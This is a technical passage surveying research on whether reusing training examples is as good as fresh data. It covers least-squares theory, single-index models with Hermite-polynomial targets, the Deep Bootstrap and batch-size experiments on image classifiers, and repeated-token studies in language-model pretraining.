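In simulations with the same exponents, the fitted error rates were close to the predicted −0.25 and −0.33 when data was scarce relative to model size. The proofs assume that examples are drawn independently from the dataset, but the simulations reused them in order on each pass, so the result does not seem to depend on which of these sampling methods is used.

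### When the gain from extra passes runs out

Rates that omit constants don't show whether a second pass helps as much as a full new dataset or only half of one. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, calculate the constant for a simpler kind of least squares, with a fixed number d of weights and inputs that vary in every direction. They define the effective reuse rate as the factor by which the dataset would have to grow for one pass over it to match K passes over the original. Each run uses a constant learning rate, tuned separately for its number of passes.

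When K is much smaller than log N, the effective reuse rate is almost exactly K, so every pass is worth as much as a fresh dataset. When K is much larger than log N, the rate levels off at

(r/4) · log N

where r is the average variance of the inputs over all directions divided by the smallest. If r = 10, this ceiling is about 35 for a million examples and 52 for a billion. The population loss then stays σ²d/(2N) above its minimum however many more passes follow, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With fresh samples it would keep falling towards the minimum. For inputs whose variances follow a power law, the ceiling grows as a power of N, which fits the N^(a/b−1) passes in the analysis of Lin and colleagues.

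These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theorem applies to very large N and assumes that K grows no faster than N^0.1. Without hidden constants, N^0.1 exceeds log N only beyond about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ examples. Yan and colleagues say they chose the exponent 0.1 for convenience.

The logarithm also comes partly from comparing reuse with a single pass that uses its data inefficiently. With a constant learning rate, a single pass has to compromise between learning quickly and averaging out the label noise, which makes it worse by a factor of log N. Yan and colleagues note that a suitably decaying learning rate removes this factor. Reuse can then improve on a single pass by at most a constant multiple of the ratio between the largest and smallest input variances, which does not grow with N. The section on repeated data in generative models discusses whether the same holds for language models.

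### Finding one direction among many

In least squares, a step on a repeated example is at best about as good as a step on a new one. Repeated examples can be more useful than new ones when a network must first learn which features of the input matter.

The simplest such problem is a single-index model. The input x has d independent standard normal coordinates, but the label depends only on its projection onto one unknown direction θ of length 1:

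y = g(z), where z = θ · x

Training has to turn a neuron's weight vector w towards θ. Both vectors have length 1, so their overlap m is the cosine of the angle between them. At a random start, m is about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000.

How hard this is for fresh-sample SGD depends on the information exponent of g, which Ben Arous and others introduced in 2021. Its definition uses the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other when z is standard normal. The information exponent p is the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, whose Hermite polynomial is correlated with g. It is 1 for tanh, 2 for z², and 3 for z³ − 3z, which is uncorrelated with z and z².

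A high exponent slows training because the pull towards θ is weak at the start. Leaving out constants, a step of size η raises the overlap by ηm^(p−1) on average, which is 0.0001η for p = 3 and m = 0.01. Larger steps cannot make up for this. An input has length about √d, so each step also moves w sideways by about η√d, and rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about η²d/2. The gain exceeds this loss only if η is below about m^(p−2)/d. In the example, η can be at most about 10⁻⁶, so each step adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to the overlap and doubling it takes about 10⁸ steps.

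One-pass SGD generally needs about d steps for p = 1, d log d for p = 2, and d^(p−1) for larger p. It uses a new example at every step, so it needs the same number of examples.

### What a second use of an example changes

Three groups showed in 2024 that reusing examples can avoid this slow start. The mechanism is easiest to see in a single neuron with output σ(w · x), where σ is its activation function. Suppose it starts from w = 0, the loss rewards only the product of output and label, and two gradient steps use the same example (x, y). The first step gives

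w = η y σ′(0) x

The neuron's input on this example is now w · x = ησ′(0)‖x‖² y. Since ‖x‖² is about d, a learning rate of about 1/d makes this a constant c times the label. The second step adds

η y σ′(cy) x

The label now enters through yσ′(cy), which contains y², y³ and higher powers if σ is sufficiently curved. Some of these powers may be correlated with z even when y is not. For g = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is 0 and the average of y³z is 324. The transformed label therefore has information exponent 1 instead of 3, and the update pulls the neuron towards θ at full strength.

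A second step on a different example would not do this, because two independent inputs have a dot product of only about √d. With η = 1/d and d = 10,000, the first step would change the neuron's input by about 0.01 on the new example, compared with a change of order 1 on the old one.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, call this hidden progress, because the neuron's responses to the training examples already depend on their labels before its weights have any component along θ. They prove that two gradient steps on a batch whose size is proportional to d can give an overlap that does not shrink as d grows. This works whenever some polynomial of the label is linearly correlated with the projection. In their experiment with d = 5,000, 15,000 examples and the target z³ − 3z, two steps on the same batch were enough,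 while the neuron learned nothing from steps on fresh batches of the same size.

This mechanism is limited when g is even, as z² is. Then θ and −θ give identical labels, so no function of the label can be linearly correlated with z, and the exponent is at least 2 after any transformation. The lowest exponent that a transformation can achieve is called the generative exponent. For polynomials, it is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise.

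An overlap with θ doesn't guarantee a low test error. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer network can reach low test error on any single-index polynomial with about d examples and steps, up to logarithmic factors. Any method needs at least about d examples. Their algorithm uses each batch for two steps, then draws a new one. It trains the layers one after the other, uses specially chosen activation functions, and blends each new weight vector with an earlier one to keep training stable.

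They also ran a more ordinary network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on the target z³ − 3z. Repeated training on one batch reached low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while one-pass SGD failed to find θ with far more examples. This comparison accounts for the number of examples but not the number of steps, since training on the reused batch took 16,384 full gradient steps.

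Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) compare fresh and reused samples by number of steps in *Repetita Iuvant*. Their algorithm processes one example at a time and uses each twice in a row. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the resulting weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The table shows how the number of steps grows in their experiments and gives values for d = 10,000, leaving out constants.

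| Target g(z) | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Each example used once | Each example used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | d = 10⁴ | d = 10⁴ |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 2 | d log d ≈ 9 × 10⁴ | d log d ≈ 9 × 10⁴ |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² = 10⁸ | d = 10⁴ |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ = 10¹² | d log d ≈ 9 × 10⁴ |

Using each example twice doubles the gradient computations per step, which is negligible next to a factor of 10,000. So for the third and fourth targets, reusing samples takes fewer distinct examples, fewer steps and less computation than using fresh ones, which never happens in least squares. Arnaboldi and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound of d(log d)² steps for even polynomials.

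The same work identifies targets for which using samples a second time does not help. One is the sign of a product of three projections onto different directions. Its labels are only 1 or −1, so any function of the label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, and transforming the label gives no new information. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that adding a term that depends on only one of the three directions can make the target learnable, because the network finds that direction and then uses it to find the other two.

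### Large steps matter as much as repetition

The transformed label appears only if the first of the two steps is large enough. In the expansion of the second gradient, the coefficient of yᵏ is proportional to (ηd)^(k−1), where η is the first step's learning rate. At η = 1/d, this factor is 1 for every power. At η = 1/d² with d = 10,000, it is 10⁻⁸ for y³, and the update is almost the same as in ordinary SGD.

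Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, prove that as the first learning rate shrinks, the number of examples the algorithm needs rises from the rate set by the generative exponent to the one-pass rate set by the information exponent. Using data twice is therefore not enough to reach the generative exponent's rate. They also point out that the best known guarantees for full-batch gradient flow still depend on the information exponent, although gradient flow uses the whole dataset at every instant.

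This does not prove that gradient flow fails, since those guarantees give only a sufficient number of examples. Dandi and colleagues expect reuse to help gradient flow on a fixed dataset, because small steps on the same data can add up over a long run. The theorem of Tsiolis and colleagues covers only algorithms that use each batch for a constant number of steps, so it does not settle the matter.

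Reusing examples isn't necessary either. Tsiolis and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-pass training with a different loss function had the same advantage, since a suitable loss can transform the label directly. They also propose a method that keeps the squared loss and updates each layer only once per example. It updates a neuron's output weight before its input weights, with a separate learning rate. The updated output weight depends on the label, so the gradient for the input weights contains y². For z³ − 3z, the squared label has information exponent 2, so about d examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, if the output layer's learning rate is large enough.

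The large factors in the table therefore reflect a weakness of plain one-pass SGD with the squared loss, not of fresh data in general. A learner with fresh examples and a better update rule can avoid them.

### Many passes over the whole dataset

Reusing each example once cannot help with targets that are even functions, such as z², whose generative exponent is already 2. In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) ask whether many passes can remove the factor of log d that one-pass SGD needs for these targets. They study noiseless labels, standard normal inputs, and a single neuron with the same activation function as the target.

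For the plain quadratic, g(z) = z², Kovačević and colleagues study full-batch gradient flow that keeps w at length 1 and maximises the average product of output and label. They prove that if N is much smaller than d log d, the final overlap between w and θ goes to zero as d grows.

The cause is a few extreme labels. In this model, gradient flow turns w towards the top eigenvector of the matrix

A = (2/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ

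On average, A has eigenvalue 6 along θ and 2 in every other direction, so with enough data θ is the top eigenvector. But the largest of N labels is about 2 log N, and that example alone contributes an eigenvalue of about 4d log N/N along its own input. For d = 10,000, this exceeds 6 until N reaches about 75,000. Below that, a full-batch learner tends to align with that input instead of θ, however many passes it makes over the data.

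Capping the activation at a large constant Q removes the problem. The function g(z) is then z² for small z and levels off for large z, so no example can contribute more than about 2Qd/N. Kovačević and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches a large overlap when N is at least a constant times Q⁴d, with no logarithmic factor. One-pass SGD still needs about d log d examples for the capped target. This lower bound, from earlier work, covers the same loss with one example per step and learning rates up to order 1/d, so it does not rule out a better one-pass method with other batch sizes or step schedules.

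They also study ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from weights of length d⁻¹⁵. With N at least a constant times Q⁴d, w converges to θ itself, up to sign, and the search for the right direction takes about log d steps. Each step computes N gradients, so with N proportional to d the search takes on the order of d log d gradient computations. This is the same order as one-pass SGD, so gradient descent again needs fewer distinct examples but not less computation.

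The proven separation is also small and far from practical sizes. For d = 10,000, log d is about 9, and Q⁴ is 4,096 at Q = 8, so full-batch training has the larger proven requirement unless its constant is tiny. The simulations are more favourable, since with Q = 8 the overlap at a fixed ratio of examples to coordinates hardly changed as d grew, whereas the plain quadratic needed a ratio that grew like log d.

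## Fresh and reused samples in deep networks

In mathematically solvable models, reusing examples performed anywhere from slightly worse to far better than fresh sampling, depending on the problem and the step size. No theory predicts which case a deep image classifier resembles, so researchers have trained the same networks both ways and compared the test errors.

### The Deep Bootstrap experiment

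Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, train a network on a fixed dataset and then run the same code again with new images in every minibatch. The architecture, batch size and learning rates stay the same. After any number of steps,

test error with reused examples = test error with fresh examples + bootstrap error

The usual split of test error into training error and generalisation gap is little help when a network fits every training example, because the training error is then zero and the gap equals the test error. The new split divides test error into the error with fresh examples, which depends only on how quickly the network learns from unlimited data, and the bootstrap error, which is the extra test error from reusing examples.

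Training on 50,000 images for 100 epochs takes 5 million draws, so a run of the same length on fresh samples needs 5 million different images, far more than CIFAR-10 has. To get enough images, Nakkiran and colleagues built CIFAR-5m. They sampled 6 million images from a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into images) trained on CIFAR-10, and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. They used 5 million for training and the rest for testing. With 128 images per minibatch, a full run takes about 39,000 steps.

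The generated images are close to real CIFAR-10 images but not equivalent to them. A ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 generated images misclassified 11.0% of the real CIFAR-10 test images, while one trained on real images misclassified 5.0%. The comparison between fresh and reused images is fair because both runs draw from the same generator, but it needs a check on real photographs.

Nakkiran and colleagues measure soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose 80% of the images with a certain look are cats and 20% are dogs. With unlimited fresh data, a classifier learns to predict "cat" every time and is wrong 20% of the time. A network that has fitted every label in a fixed dataset tends to reproduce the mixture, predicting "cat" for about 80% of such images, and is wrong 32% of the time. More data would not close this gap. The soft errors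 agree, however, because the fresh-data network gives the two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so its soft error is also 32%. Nakkiran and colleagues also preferred soft error because the bootstrap error was often smaller when measured this way, so the choice somewhat favours their claim. With ordinary error, the bootstrap error was often still reasonably small, but less regular.

Both runs stop when the network trained on the fixed dataset reaches 1% training error. Without this rule the bootstrap error would grow, since the run on fresh samples keeps improving after the other has almost fit its training data. The claim that the bootstrap error is small therefore applies only until training on the fixed dataset converges.

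### How close the two runs stay

Nakkiran and colleagues first compared standard architectures, from fully connected networks to modern convolutional ones, each at three learning rates. At the end of training, networks trained on fresh images and networks trained on reused images had very close soft errors, although the fresh runs used 100 times as many distinct images. The agreement also held for a Vision Transformer and for the Adam optimiser.

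To test whether this depended on well-known designs, they randomly sampled 500 convolutional networks from a large family, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters. The two soft errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other.

A check on real photographs used 155,000 ImageNet pictures of hunting dogs and birds, which networks learned to tell apart. One run used 10,000 pictures for 120 epochs. The other took the same number of steps on all 155,000, just under eight passes, with random cropping and flipping to make the repeats differ. The errors were again close. The comparison is approximate because neither run had entirely fresh data.

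Networks trained on fixed and fresh data agree for longer than least squares would suggest. Paquette and colleagues expected their equations for the two cases to diverge by about one pass over the dataset, but the networks in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments stayed close for as many as 100 passes. Nakkiran and colleagues do not explain why.

D-CONV is a deep convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters. D-FC replaces every convolutional layer with a fully connected one, so it has 1.17 billion parameters and can represent every function that D-CONV can. Both reached nearly zero error on 50,000 training images, but D-CONV did much better on test images. It also learned much faster on fresh images, and the test curves for fresh and reused images were almost identical for both networks. The usual account of implicit regularisation, that SGD leads the convolutional network to better solutions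 among those that fit the data, does not explain its advantage on fresh images, where there was no finite set to fit.

This doesn't fully answer the question, because it leaves unexplained why SGD learns the right function sooner with a convolutional network. Learning it sooner is also a preference for some functions over others, but this preference acts throughout training and doesn't require a choice among perfect fits at the end.

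The same reasoning explains the effect of a larger dataset. Increasing the number of training images made the two runs agree more closely, but it mainly delayed when the network fitted its data. A run on a small dataset followed roughly the same curve as a run on a large one until the network had fitted the smaller dataset, so it left the curve earlier.

### When reuse costs more

The bootstrap error was larger with few training images and without random cropping and flipping. It can also be large in networks whose test error falls, rises and falls again during training.

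Nakkiran and colleagues also give a linear example with 1,000 input coordinates, ten of variance 1 and the rest of variance 0.1. The correct output is the first coordinate. A model trained on 20 reused examples did much worse than one trained on fresh data, because 20 examples cannot determine 1,000 weights. When they changed the correct output to the sign of that coordinate and used 100 examples, the gap between fresh and reused data stayed small. Part of the reason may be that no linear model can fit a sign exactly. Even the best one has a mean squared error of 1 − 2/π, about 0.36, which limits how much fresh data can reduce the error.

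A ResNet-18 had a similar soft error whether it was trained on fresh or reused images, but its test loss differed drastically. Training to convergence on a fixed dataset makes the weights grow, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. If the probability of the correct label drops from 0.01 to 0.0001 on an image that the network gets wrong, the soft error rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999, but the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, doubles from 4.6 to 9.2.

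### Data augmentation as approximate fresh sampling

Data augmentation by random cropping and flipping lies between using a fixed dataset and drawing fresh samples. The standard recipe for CIFAR images adds a border of four pixels, cuts out a random square of the original size, and mirrors it half of the time. This gives 81 positions and two orientations, or 162 versions of each image. Over 100 epochs, a network trains on about 75 different versions of each image on average, so 50,000 images yield about 3.7 million different inputs. The fresh run has 5 million, but augmented versions add far less information than new images would, because they show the same object with the same label.

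When Nakkiran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, augmentation hardly affected the run with fresh images. On the fixed dataset, it made the network take longer to fit its training images, and test error kept falling in the meantime. Augmentation also usually reduced the bootstrap error, but this effect was smaller.

AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and a fully connected network learned significantly worse from fresh images when the images were augmented, while VGG and ResNet models were unaffected. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that VGG and ResNet handle shifted images better because layers near their output average over positions.

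In *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Sedghi and Nakkiran (2021) turn this into a general rule that a good training procedure lowers test error quickly on fresh data and fits reused data slowly. Convolutions and pretraining mostly help with fresh data, and augmentation mostly slows the fitting. The results of Geiping and colleagues are consistent with the rule, since SGD did almost as well with ten fixed augmented copies of each image as with new random copies at every step. Most of the benefit came from a more varied dataset, not from an endless supply of new versions.

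### Small and large minibatches

The Deep Bootstrap runs use the same batch size for fresh and reused images, so they don't show how much SGD noise contributes. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) varied the batch size with both fresh and reused samples, using a ResNet-18, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, and the language model GPT-2-small.

| Network | Fixed dataset | Fresh sampling |
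|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50,000 CIFAR-5m images | CIFAR-5m in a single pass |
| ConvNeXt-T | 128,000 ImageNet images | Ten passes over ImageNet with augmentation |
| GPT-2-small | About 100 million tokens of web text | Web text in a single pass |

On a fixed dataset, large batches reduced the loss faster per step at first, then stopped improving, and runs with smaller batches overtook them. With fresh sampling, larger batches had lower loss after any given number of steps.

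After the same number of steps, a run with a batch size of 512 has used eight times as many examples as a run with a batch size of 64, and with fresh sampling it has also seen eight times as many different examples. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the ResNet-18 results against the number of examples, larger batches did worse with both fresh and reused samples. They conclude that small batches save computation on fresh data but do not lead to better solutions.

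### Lowering the noise partway through

Large batches could outperform small ones on fresh data for two reasons. SGD noise might send training into a different region, with different functions and a higher loss. Or high-noise and low-noise runs might follow the same path, with the high-noise run making less progress. Vyas and colleagues call this shared path the "golden path" and argue that, in natural settings with fresh data, SGD stays near the path that noiseless gradient descent would take.

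One experiment tested whether the gradient noise from small batches takes training to a worse region or only slows it down. GPT-2-small was trained with batches of 64 and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps, about 60% of the way through, without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted to the right as if the switched run were some steps behind. If the noise had taken training to a worse region, quieter gradients should not have restored the same curve so quickly. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, the curves matched without any shift.

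Reversing the switch had the opposite effect. When the batch size dropped from 512 to 64, the loss jumped up and then followed a shifted version of the small-batch curve.

Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the predictions. For each test input, they computed the total variation distance between the two networks' probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, the distance between probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.1. They trained one ResNet-18 with a batch size of 32 for the first 1,500 of 12,000 steps and 512 for the rest, and trained others with 512 throughout.

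At equal loss, the switched network was as far from a large-batch network as two large-batch networks with different random starting weights were from each other. A network that kept the small batches was farther from the large-batch network. GPT-2-small behaved the same way.

Using runs with different starting weights as the baseline might hide any effect of noise that is smaller than the effect of the starting weights. Vyas and colleagues repeated the ResNet test with runs from the same starting weights, and the result held. The test averages over the test set, so it cannot detect a difference confined to rare inputs.

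They do not claim the hypothesis holds everywhere. Noise can help SGD escape sharp minima in simple constructed problems, and their own runs on fixed datasets ended in different places. They prove the hypothesis only for a quadratic loss with added Gaussian noise. In that case, as in least squares, SGD follows the gradient descent path on average, and the noise can only raise the expected loss.

### Weight decay still helps on fresh data

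Fresh sampling may still need regularisation, even though there is no finite training set to overfit. Otherwise, the finding about batch size would be trivial.

Vyas and colleagues tested the argument with weight decay on CIFAR-5m. A small amount gave a lower test loss than none, even though every image was new. One example on one dataset is enough to refute the general claim. Weight decay must have helped the network reduce the population loss within the available steps, since there were no repeated images to memorise.

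This could happen through normalisation. ResNets rescale the output of most layers, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant c leaves the function unchanged but divides the gradient by c. The size of a step relative to the weights is then proportional to η/c², where η is the learning rate. Shrinking the weights by 10% makes each relative step about 23% larger, which can speed up learning. Vyas and colleagues do not test this explanation.

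Fresh sampling removes one role of a regulariser, but a regulariser might still help optimisation. Experiments were needed to show that SGD noise did not help optimisation in these settings.

### Why the two studies agree

Nakkiran and colleagues found that reusing samples hardly matters, while Vyas and colleagues found that it reverses the effect of batch size. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Nakkiran and colleagues stop at 1% training error, and the reversal comes mainly after the large-batch runs have reached a plateau. Before the plateau, the fixed-dataset runs of Vyas and colleagues also follow their runs with fresh data. Vyas and colleagues also trained their ResNets without augmentation, the setting in which Nakkiran and colleagues found larger gaps between fresh and reused samples.

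The bootstrap framework also suggests why small batches might do better on a fixed dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that two runs on 50,000 images, with batch sizes of 32 and 512, both fit their images after 40 epochs. Each has made 2 million draws, but the small-batch run has taken about 62,500 steps and the large-batch run about 3,900. If the bootstrap error is small, each run ends close to the error of a fresh run with the same batch size and number of steps. Both fresh runs would use 2 million images, and smaller batches did better at equal numbers of fresh images. The advantage of small batches late in training could therefore come partly from their more efficient use of images, which requires no special preference among perfect fits.

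This cannot be the full explanation, because the gradient penalty improved Geiping and colleagues' full-batch training without any extra steps. The bootstrap framework also does not cover what happens after convergence, when the noise may well have most of its effect.

### The same function with different weights

Neither study rules out that noise determines which weights a network uses to compute a given function, because Nakkiran and colleagues compare only test performance and Vyas and colleagues compare losses and predictions. Vyas and colleagues state that a simple version of their hypothesis fails for weights, since swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function.

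Arditi and colleagues trained a network that learned the identity from fresh noisy labels, and the noise moved its weights along a curve of solutions with the same population loss. Comparing loss curves or predictions would have shown almost no difference, as the golden path hypothesis predicts.

Weights that give the same test error now can still have different effects later. Take the model y = abx again, with the equivalent weights (1, 1) and (2, 1/2). If training continues on a new task, one small gradient step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second, so the second model starts to change more than twice as fast. Rounding the weights to save memory also tends to change the second model's output more, because the variance of the error in ab is proportional to the same sum if the rounding errors are independent with equal variance.

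Language-model training with fresh data gives some reason to expect effects like these. In Cattaneo and Shigida's single-pass experiment, batch size determined whether a larger β₂ in Adam raised or lowered the sharpness of the final weights, meaning how much a small change in them can raise the loss. They cite work that links sharpness after pretraining to the accuracy lost when weights are rounded and to forgetting during later training. Their runs may differ in the functions they learned, so the experiment doesn't isolate the choice among weights that compute the same function.

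### Tests in newer models

Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, compared batch sizes in language models trained in a single pass over web text. They also tried a schedule that starts with the small batch and increases it as the weights move further from their initial values. All runs for a given model used the same number of tokens, so runs with larger batches took fewer steps. The table gives the validation loss.

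| Parameters | Small batch | Large batch | Growing batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 | 3.514 | 3.435 |
| 600 million | 2.919 | 2.871 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.685 | 2.670 | 2.633 |

For the two larger models, the large batch outperformed the small batch with no more data and only 3% to 6% as many steps. This is a harder test for large batches than the equal-step comparison of Vyas and colleagues, so the result supports the view that noise has no hidden benefit on fresh data. For the smallest model, the small batch did better. Fazla and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the small batch and derived the other learning rates from it, which they note should favour small batches.

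The growing batch did better in every comparison, with between 5% and 9% of the steps of the small-batch runs. This fits the golden path hypothesis. If early noise does not divert training from that path, a run can begin with noisy steps that need little compute, with little harm to the result, provided that it reduces the noise later.

Fazla and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on reused images, again with the same number of epochs for each batch size. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the small batch had the highest training loss and the lowest test loss. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, the large batch had the lower test loss, 0.914 against 0.926. The bigger fixed dataset thus behaved more like fresh sampling, although training used each image 90 times, in different crops.

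### Tasks where repeated examples win

The bootstrap error can also be negative. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers with up to 35 million parameters on arithmetic, where a program can generate unlimited examples. They held the number of training steps fixed and varied the number of distinct examples.

In one task, networks had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million, and were scored on how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 they predicted correctly. After about a billion draws, networks trained on fresh examples scored 27 on average, and networks trained on 25 million examples, each repeated about 42 times, scored 62.

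The difference was larger for multiplying two numbers modulo 67. After 600 million draws, networks trained on fresh examples were still at chance accuracy, about 3%, while those trained on 50 million examples repeated 12 times averaged 60%. Even after 2 billion draws, none of the 19 networks trained on fresh examples had learned the task. Networks that reused 10 million examples or fewer overfitted and learned nothing useful. On a third task, computing the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices, three of five networks learned from 50 million examples repeated ten times, and none of five learned from fresh examples.

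Charton and Kempe raised the average score on the divisor task from 25 to 67 by drawing a quarter of the examples from a fixed random set of 50,000 and generating the rest afresh. Choosing the repeated examples carefully did not reliably improve on choosing them at random. The improvement required each minibatch to mix repeated and fresh examples.

These results are consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' claim about image classification, but they show that it doesn't extend to every task. A plausible explanation is that image classifiers start improving almost at once, while accuracy on the multiplication task rose in sudden steps after long plateaus. One-pass SGD stalls in a similar way on the single-index targets of the previous section, where using the same example a second time provided the missing signal.

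However, the mechanism cannot be quite the same. The proofs for single-index models rely on two steps taken on the same example in close succession. In the divisor experiment, each repeated example reappeared after about 200,000 others, or roughly 3,100 minibatches, so any effect it had needed to last through thousands of updates.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) offers a different explanation for a related task, in which a transformer must learn which few parts of its input matter. Repeating some examples makes the network learn the weights for those examples' directions sooner. It then attends more to the relevant parts of the input, which speeds up learning in the other directions too. The improvement also appeared on data without repetition. On this account, repetition helps partly by concentrating training on a few inputs, and the network needs no special memory for examples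 it has already seen.

*Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) also attributes the gain to sampling biases in small datasets. It compares runs with equal computation, measured as batch size times the number of steps, and includes single-index targets built from Hermite polynomials as well as algorithmic tasks for transformers. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that several passes over a small set can beat one pass over a larger set for fine-tuning language models on long worked solutions.

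## Repeated training data in large generative models

Developers used to train most large language models on each piece of text only once, which is close to fresh sampling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the compute spent on pre-training (a language model's initial, general training) grows fourfold. More of that compute therefore goes into repeated passes over the same text.

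### The four-pass rule and its exceptions

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much extra passes over the same data help. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. This led to the common rule that up to about four passes are almost as good as training on new data.

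"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" fits a formula in which U tokens repeated r times after the first pass are worth U(1 + 15(1 − e^(−r/15))) fresh tokens. Four passes over a dataset are worth 3.7 fresh datasets of the same size, sixteen are worth 10.5, and the limit is 16. Under this formula, the benefit of each extra pass shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. In the experiments, however, the loss rose partway through training when a model made too many passes, such as 44.

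Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found that repeating a small part of the training data can harm a model. They drew 90% of the training tokens from unique text and 10% from a small repeated set. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one half its size. The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. They suspect that the model can memorise the repeated text at this point, but only by using much of its capacity. When 3% of the tokens were repeated, the effect on test loss was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15%, but the effect on copying, tested by having the model continue a repeated paragraph, was equivalent to shrinking it by up to two thirds.

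Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with training budgets based on the Chinchilla scaling law, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Loss was highest at about 1,400 repeats for a model with 34 million parameters and at 155 for one with 344 million. At these peaks, loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats. Because loss falls slowly with compute, the increase for the largest model was equivalent to wasting about a third of the compute, although that estimate relies on a curve fitted to only six runs. In Charton and Kempe's arithmetic tasks, by contrast, mixing a small repeated set with fresh examples helped.

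### Why larger models sometimes tolerate fewer passes

Studies have disagreed about how model size affects the number of useful passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, show that the answer depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for one to sixteen passes, and compared each with single-pass runs of the same model. They define the value of a repeated token as

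η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the total including repeats, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in a single pass. For example, if four passes over 100 million tokens match one pass over 340 million, then η = 240/300 = 0.8.

A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every training budget. The average value fell with more passes. It reached half a fresh token at about four to five passes for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes for a budget of 300 tokens per parameter, where budgets include repeated tokens.

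Chai and Xiong also measured the cost of using repeated tokens instead of the same number of fresh ones. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

0.02 · z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

The penalty for four passes is therefore about 0.05 at a total of 5 tokens per parameter, 0.012 at 20 and 0.002 at 100. This explains why the four-pass rule worked well for Muennighoff and colleagues, whose models were trained on a total of about 20 tokens per parameter.

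For a fixed dataset, z grows with the model. On one billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong instead gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of passes on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

For least squares with a decaying learning rate, Yan and colleagues expect the benefit of reuse over a single pass to stop growing with the dataset. Chai and Xiong also used decaying learning rates, yet in their language models the best number of passes grew roughly as the square root of the number of unique tokens per parameter. However, the least-squares theory assumes far more examples than weights, and these models had at most about eight unique tokens per parameter.

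Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found a different trend in models with 14 to 600 million parameters trained for up to 64 passes. They conclude that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter grows, and that four passes are right only for models with about 3 billion parameters and a standard budget. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' method, which infers the value of repeats from a fitted formula for the loss. Where the loss curve is flat, a small error in the formula becomes a large error in the value. The training recipes also differ, since Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay and Chai and Xiong used none.

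The order of the repeats also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong divided the text into large blocks and, in one experiment, trained on each block several times in a row instead of going through all the text before repeating any. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, although every token appeared equally often. Shuffling the blocks within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01. In single-index models, reuse helped because the model took two steps in quick succession on the same example, but that mechanism does not seem to dominate here.

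Training on blocks several times in a row also nearly removed the generalisation gap, the difference in loss between text the model had trained on and new text. But the model got worse, so a small gap alone is not evidence of good training.

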